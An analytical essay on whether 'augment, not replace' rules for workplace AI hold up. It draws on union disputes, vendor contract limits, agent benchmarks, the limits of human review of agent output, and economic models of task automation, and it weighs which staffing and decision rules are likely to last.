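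The second step of their argument also supports the other side. By their reasoning, a restriction is easiest to keep where the alternative works about as well at nearly the same cost, as is true of many uses of AI today. A bank that would save 3% by replacing its advisers could give up the saving without much trouble, whereas one that would save 60% would come under pressure from its rivals. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect rules against replacement to come under more strain as AI improves, but not to think they never work.

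### A narrow limit that decided a contract

Anthropic turned down business in 2026 over limits other than "augment, not replace". It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

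Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's AI isn't reliable enough for them, so the limit had nothing to do with soldiers' jobs. But unlike most augmentation principles, it names two specific uses and was written by a company that could withhold the product and was prepared to lose the customer. People could still argue about when a weapon becomes "fully" autonomous, just as terminal operators can argue about "fully-automated" cranes. That didn't matter here, because the Pentagon wanted to remove the limit rather than clarify it.

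A vendor that wanted to refuse customers who replace workers would have a harder job. It would need an equally specific limit, such as a ban on using its product to run a call centre with no human agents, and it would have to give up a good deal of revenue, since many customers buy AI to save labour.

Google's employees tried to restrain the company's work for the Pentagon. A researcher complained to Fortune (2026) that many staff didn't know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. In 2018, protests inside the company helped end its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. The researcher thinks such pressure is harder to organise now that automation is shrinking the industry's workforce. If so, replacing workers also removes some of the people who could hold a company to its principles.

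### Disputes after signature or launch

Disputes over AI systems already in use usually concern something more specific than augmentation. At the news organisation Politico, the union contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would significantly affect journalists' work. It also required human oversight where AI was used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and it later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union filed a grievance, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract.

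The union had to show that management had launched the products without the required notice and that no editor had properly overseen them. It didn't have to show that the software had cost anyone a job or had replaced journalists instead of assisting them. Politico could argue that the summaries were a new kind of product that no reporter used to write, which might have been a good defence under a task test but didn't help against a rule about notice.

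As with the hotel workers' clauses, an employer can comply next time by giving notice and negotiating. The oversight rule lasts longer, because it applies to every summary the software produces.

In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to the bank, the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them.

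The employees benefited, but the principle had little to do with it. The union won because it could show that the work still needed doing. If the bot had handled the calls, that argument would have failed, and the bank could have made the cuts as long as it followed the normal redundancy rules.

The bank decided to cut the jobs within weeks of launching the bot, when it had very little evidence about how many calls the bot would settle. A rule requiring employers to wait six months, then show the union their call volumes, overtime and queues before cutting any jobs, would have exposed the mistake without a tribunal and without anyone having to decide whether the bot augmented the staff.

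## Whether AI agents remove the distinction

Commonwealth Bank's staff kept their jobs because the voice bot had not done their work. A good AI agent might have done it. Agents carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one, and there is a simple argument that they make it pointless to ask whether AI augments people or replaces them:

1. An agent can take over a whole workflow, such as handling an insurance claim from the first email to the payment.
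2. One person can direct many agents at once.
3. That person gets far more done than before, so the agents augment them.
4. Their colleagues used to do the same work, and the employer no longer needs them unless there is far more of it to do.

The same purchase then augments one person and replaces the others, so both labels fit.

Older technology raised the same problem, as with the patented technology that helped computer scientists but automated the work of billing clerks, but agents raise it on a larger scale. If a tool makes support staff 15% faster, most of them will still have their jobs a year later, so it makes sense to ask whether the tool helps them. That question applies to hardly any of the original workers if an agent lets one person do the work of ten, because few of them remain in the job.

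### What agents can do now

The first step of the argument was weak until recently. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to a figure published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so an assessor who tested either would have found about half the success rate.

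A score of 41.3% also means that nearly six projects in ten fell short, so a client who gives an agent ten projects has to check all ten to find the four or so that are good enough. Freelance projects also come with a brief and a finished product to deliver, whereas much office work depends on knowing the customers and the history. But freelancers are the people most exposed to this result, and a rule about positions or layoffs doesn't protect them because they aren't on anyone's payroll.

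*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) documents an example of the second step, in which Sumner's tool for running JavaScript programs was moved to the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and he thought a rewrite would take a small team a full year. Claude did it in 11 days under his supervision.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Then he tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the new version, two others looked for errors, and another fixed what they found. Up to 64 instances worked at once. When they began to undo each other's work, Sumner changed their instructions instead of repairing the files by hand.

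Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had reasons to tell a success story. The example also supports the second step of the argument much better than the fourth. He says Bun could not have paused bug fixes and new features for a year, and his plan had been to tighten the rules for the old code instead. If so, the agents did work that nobody would otherwise have done. At a company that had already hired ten contractors for a similar rewrite, agents could have replaced them.

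### Ten people, 200 cases and one supervisor

Suppose ten people handle 200 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives them 24 minutes per case. Their employer buys AI agents to handle all the cases, keeps one person to supervise the agents and lets the other nine go. The supervisor has 2.4 minutes per case.

The employer could instead buy the same agents and keep all its staff. Each person would still have 24 minutes per case and could spend that time questioning the agents' conclusions or phoning the customer. The table applies the four tests to both plans.

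| Test | One supervisor stays | All ten stay |
|---|---|---|
| Task test | Forbid | Forbid |
| Decision test | Allow if she approves every case and answers for it | Allow if they approve every case and answer for it |
| Jobs test | Forbid | Allow |
| Expertise test | Forbid in the full version, allow in the narrow one | Depends on what the ten still need to know |

The task test still gives a clear result, but the result is the same for both plans, even though nine people lose their jobs under one and nobody does under the other. An employer could also dispute the result by arguing that the supervisor still handles the cases, only faster. The drafter would have to add that approving finished work doesn't count as performing it. The test doesn't cover work like the Bun rewrite, which no person was doing.

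The two plans differ on the jobs test. Growth could save the nine jobs, but the employer would need 2,000 cases a day to keep ten people busy at the supervisor's pace. By Bessen's formula, if the labour per case and the price both fell by 90%, ten jobs would become about 32 with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, and about three with an elasticity of 0.5. I wouldn't put much weight on either number, because elasticities estimated from ordinary price changes are a poor guide to a 90% cut.

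The deployment fails the broader version of the expertise test if other employers do the same, because ten trained people will compete for each supervisor's job and their skills will lose value, even if the winner is paid well. It passes the narrower version, which only asks whether less-trained people would fill the same job, because the remaining job probably needs a more experienced person than before. The narrower version therefore protects the standard of a job but not the number of people who hold one. A drafter could partly close this gap by asking how a new recruit would learn enough to become the next supervisor when there are no longer any junior posts.

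Only the decision test clearly allows the first plan, so a lot depends on whether the supervisor's approval is worth anything.

### What a check is worth in 2.4 minutes

At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the supervisor can read just under 600 words per case, with no time left to think. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, half as long as doing the work, she can check 40 cases a day. She signs all 200, but if the agents get 10 wrong and she picks her 40 at random, she will find two of the mistakes on average. She could instead skim all 200 and hope the mistakes are obvious.

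Towards AI's *Augmentation vs Automation* describes an October 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who compared 48 professionals with four agent systems on 16 long tasks. People were about 24% more efficient when AI assisted them, but about 18% less efficient when it did the whole task, because they had to verify the result. Agents have improved a lot since, so people should now spend less time fixing their work. But a better agent's files take just as long to read, and an employer who reports a tenfold gain has probably also cut down on checking.

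People who work with AI also misjudge when to trust it. In the support centres, some staff relied on the assistant even when it made their chats worse, and others ignored it. A supervisor with 2.4 minutes is much more likely to rely on the AI too much than to ignore it, because accepting its output is the only quick option.

As agents improve, it gets harder to say what a human supervisor contributes. If agents get one case in 200 wrong, a supervisor who approves everything without looking is right 99.5% of the time. Reviewing the cases can raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and only if she stays alert through 199 correct cases to find the wrong one. IBM's bank had this problem with its fraud clerks.

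Other AI systems can do some of the checking. Sumner couldn't have read the new code himself, since a million lines in 11 days is 63 lines a minute, day and night. He relied on the AI reviewers, which saw only the changed code and not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. They caught serious bugs in code that looked plausible and compiled without errors.

Adding more AI reviewers soon stops helping. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent judges would have. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so nine approvals of a claim are weaker support than they might seem.

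Sumner also had Bun's automatic tests, which included a million checks and didn't depend on the language he was replacing. Most offices have nothing comparable. For example, no such test can check whether an insurer was right to refuse a claim. The closest substitute is a collection of old cases that experienced staff have already decided carefully, and an employer who wants to use agents should probably build one before letting those staff go.

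Hill's paper, a conceptual argument without measurements of its own, separates three things that tend to be treated as one when someone signs off on a decision. Evaluation means checking something against a criterion, such as whether a claim includes a receipt. Judgement means working out which considerations matter in the case. Authorisation means deciding whether those considerations are good enough to act on. AI can make evaluation take very little effort without making judgement or authorisation any easier.

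Hill also points out that a confidence threshold can quietly move decisions from people to software. Suppose the agents pass a case to the supervisor only when their confidence is below 90%, which happens 20 times a day. She then has 24 minutes for each case, as much as the staff used to have, and her decisions may be very good. But nobody looks at the other 180 cases. Whoever chose the 90% threshold decided which customers' cases a person reviews, and could halve her workload by lowering it.

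A rule can make that choice openly by naming the decisions that a person must make. The insurer's clause, for example, requires a handler to review and approve every refusal. If a tenth of cases end in refusal, that is again 20 a day, which one supervisor can review properly. Customers who get what they asked for have little reason to care who approved it, though the insurer might.

For decisions outside such a list, the rule needs to limit how fast reviewers work. If no reviewer may approve more than 40 cases a day, the employer needs five people to handle 200 cases a day. Requiring human decisions then also protects jobs, much as the dockworkers' requirement for one operator per machine does. Without a limit, I think the decision test is already close to worthless for this kind of work.

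### When the remaining work gains value

The supervisor's job might still be a good one. Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. This could mean better jobs, with lawyers spending their days on strategy instead of reading routine documents, or it could mean a tenth as many lawyers.

The case for the better job comes from the O-ring model of Gans and Goldfarb, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. They assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole result. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the algebra. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each and achieves a quality of a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If a machine does k of the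 tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and output becomes:

θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has four tasks, eight hours and a = 1. Working by hand, they spend two hours on each task and reach a quality of 2, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does three of the tasks at a quality of 3, the worker can spend all eight hours on the fourth, and output is 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 216. If the machine did all four tasks, output would be 81. The next table shows how the worker's contribution changes as the machine improves.

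| Machine's quality on each task | Output with a person on the last task | Output with the machine alone | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 81 | 135 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The person becomes more valuable for a while because the machine's work on the other tasks multiplies the quality of the person's work on the last one. Once the machine is nearly as good at that task as someone who spends all day on it, the person's contribution disappears quite quickly. The example leaves out the machine's cost and assumes it is equally good at every task. In practice, people would keep the task the machine does worst, so their contribution would last longer.

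Gans adds that pay may not fully keep pace with the worker's rising contribution. A better machine makes the remaining worker more valuable, but it also gives the employer a better alternative to that worker in negotiations. The model also covers only one worker's output, not how many such workers an employer wants, which again depends on demand.

Jobs with very few tasks have less protection. The newsletter essay contrasts management consultants, who do seven or eight different things, with the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks, many of whom mainly drive. It also points out that automating a job's last remaining task saves the employer a whole salary, which justifies far more investment than automating one task out of twenty. These workers could go from well paid to unnecessary without a long decline to warn them.

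### How chains remove work that people do better

A second theory, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), is less comforting for anyone who hopes to keep the tasks that people do best. It treats a job as a sequence of steps. A step that AI does is augmented if a person checks the output and automated if nobody checks it. This definition of "augmented" is looser than a union would accept, because the supervisor's 2.4 minutes would be enough to count her as augmented.

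AI can do several steps in a row with one check at the end, which they call a chain. If the check fails, the person asks the AI to try again. The expected cost of the chain is therefore the time for one check divided by the probability that the AI gets every step right. One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check the AI once | Chance that the AI succeeds |
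|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2, and the AI should do step 3 with a check, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI therefore does step 2 as well, even though it fails at that step most of the time and a person would do it at lower cost. Step 2 sits between two steps that the AI does well, and giving it to a person would prevent the AI from running all three steps with a single check at the end.

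So a worker's advantage at a task doesn't guarantee that the task stays with them, because the order of the work also matters. In another example, Demirer and colleagues take two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The firm uses no AI if the steps alternate, but gives AI both suitable steps if they come one after the other. An employer could often rearrange the work to put such steps together, so an assessor needs to ask about the planned workflow as well as the present one.

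The division of work between AI and people can also change suddenly as AI improves. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality reaches 0.5 on a scale up to 1. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does one step and a person checks it. Above that, AI does both steps and nobody checks the first. A vendor's routine update could push a system over such a threshold, turning a deployment that an assessor had approved as assistance into automation without the employer buying anything.

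Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in records of how people use Claude. Steps that AI performs tend to sit next to each other, and AI is more likely to perform a similar step where it also performs the neighbouring ones. They had a language model order each occupation's tasks, but found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had ordered. The patterns fit the theory but don't prove it, because a department that likes AI might use it for everything it does.

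The theory probably overstates the benefits of long chains because it assumes that one check at the end takes the same time however many steps came before. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and say their argument holds as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. That may be true when a report contains wrong figures, because the reader can see that something is off. It is less likely to be true when an agent refuses a claim after misreading an email, because the refusal letter could look perfect.

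Chains also affect pay because, in the model, employers pay for the skill needed to check the last step, and nobody needs the skills for the steps in between. The supervisor keeps her expertise premium if she has to know how to assess a claim in order to judge a finished one. If she can judge it with a checklist, the employer will give the job to someone who earns less.

She may also lose the ability to judge if she never handles a case herself. *Workflows and Automation* models people who get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group changes little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a much bigger effect. A rule could require staff to handle some cases from start to finish every week. The employer would lose some time, but juniors would have somewhere to learn.

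### Should we drop the question or change the technology?

In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (October 2026), Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan say they think the question is outdated. They say it made sense when AI helped employees with individual tasks, but agents can now carry out entire workflows, so leaders should ask how to redesign those workflows for growth instead of only to cut costs. They advise choosing a small number of valuable workflows, preparing employees for new roles, and using the time saved to develop new products, markets and jobs.

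*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes augmentation and automation as the first two stages of adoption and predicts the greatest disruption in a third, when organisations rebuild their workflows around delegating to machines. According to the paper, most organisations are still speeding up workflows designed before AI. If the prediction is right, the task test will get harder to apply, because a rebuilt workflow may have no step that matches what a particular person used to do.

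This is good advice for a chief executive, and without a rule that forces the employer to keep them, only growth would keep all ten of our case handlers in work. But it doesn't help the nine if the growth never comes. "We will use the savings to create new jobs" is as hard to enforce as "augment, not replace", unless the employer says how many jobs, by when and for whom. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan also include "substitution risk" in what to consider when choosing workflows. If that covers the risk of replacing staff, leaders still have to decide whether a deployment augments or replaces them, but they do so in private.

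Unger and Narayanan, writing two weeks earlier, argue that agents do not have to work this way. They blame the current direction partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. Most agents are black boxes. Developers judge them by their final output, and users see little of how they produced it. Unger and Narayanan propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties. They also want agents fast enough for conversation, because users can't really work with an agent if they have to wait 20 minutes after every question.

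Unger and Narayanan's best argument is a thought experiment in which programmers had never shared their source code, so AI companies trained agents to produce finished programs that nobody could read. They think programmers would have hated these agents, which would have replaced them instead of amplifying their abilities. Other professions, such as law and medicine, are close to this situation because there are few public records of how people do the work step by step.

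I find this convincing about the quality of the remaining work but not about the number of people doing it. Agents' work is easiest to read in software, yet one software engineer supervised 64 instances of Claude. Readable code helped Sumner understand what went wrong and lets his team maintain the result, but it didn't create a need for more engineers on the project. An agent that shows its reasoning would also make a 24-minute review much better, but the employer chooses the staffing after the developer has chosen the design, and a supervisor with only 2.4 minutes has no time to look at the reasoning.

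Developers also need detailed records of people at work to build white box agents. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting such records to automate the work, and give Meta, which studies its own employees, as an example. An employee who lets the company record how she handles cases can't know whether the recordings will be used to build an agent that helps her or one that replaces her. A contract could require the union's consent to the recording and limit its use, which would give staff some influence before the agent is built.

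Unger and Narayanan show that some agents are better than others for the people who use them, so it is worth asking vendors whether a reviewer can see an agent's sources and intervene partway through a task. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan are right that labeling a whole deployment as augmentation or replacement no longer helps much. That is a reason to write rules about staffing and decisions, which neither argument makes unnecessary.

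### Which rules survive, and for how long

Agents make some forms of the rule useless and others more expensive.

| Form of the rule | What happens when agents arrive | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| No machine may do any task that people did | It forbids almost every agent | Until the employer can renegotiate it |
| No machine may do a named task, such as talking to therapy clients | It still works | As long as it binds competitors or customers want a person |
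| A person approves every decision | One person approves everything | It already fails for high-volume work |
| A person makes named decisions, with a limit on cases per day | It still works, and protects some jobs | Probably longest, because it costs least |
| A fixed number of staff per 1,000 cases | It still works, but costs more as agents improve | Usually one contract at a time |
| No replacing trained staff with untrained staff in the same job | It protects the jobs that remain | Until there are few such jobs |

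How easily an employer can afford a staffing ratio depends on what it sells. Suppose each of the ten people costs $240 a day, and the work costs $12 per case. With one supervisor and agents that cost $1 a case, it costs $2.20. An insurer that pays out $3,000 on an average claim could keep all ten people for an extra $9.80 per claim, about a third of 1% of the payout, and might well agree to that to avoid a strike. A call-centre company that sells only case handling could not charge five times as much as its rivals for long. Ratios should therefore last much longer where the protected work is a small part of the price, or where a law or industry-wide contract binds every employer.

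Rules that reserve decisions for people may last even after people stop being more accurate than AI. *What will remain for people to do* describes moral limits to automation, which apply to tasks where people think a person should exercise moral judgement, and considers how these limits might weaken as AI becomes more capable. A patient who is refused treatment might always want a person to be accountable for the decision. But if software were right more often, some patients would presumably prefer it, and a rule reserving the decision for staff would then need their support as well as the staff's.

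Economic theory can't establish whether or when AI will remove the distinction between augmenting and replacing workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which machines take over progressively more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can get, automation eventually reaches all of them and wages collapse. If enough very complex tasks always remain, wages keep rising forever. Nobody knows which case applies, including a company choosing a rule for its claims department.

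It can at least ensure that the rule is reviewed when the technology changes. A review every three years would have missed the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects, which took 13 months. The insurer's clause requires notice before any substantial change to the software, and a new model from the vendor should count as one. The insurer could run the new model on a few hundred old cases and have experienced handlers check the results properly and record how long it takes them. Both sides could then use that figure to negotiate how many cases one person may approve in a day.
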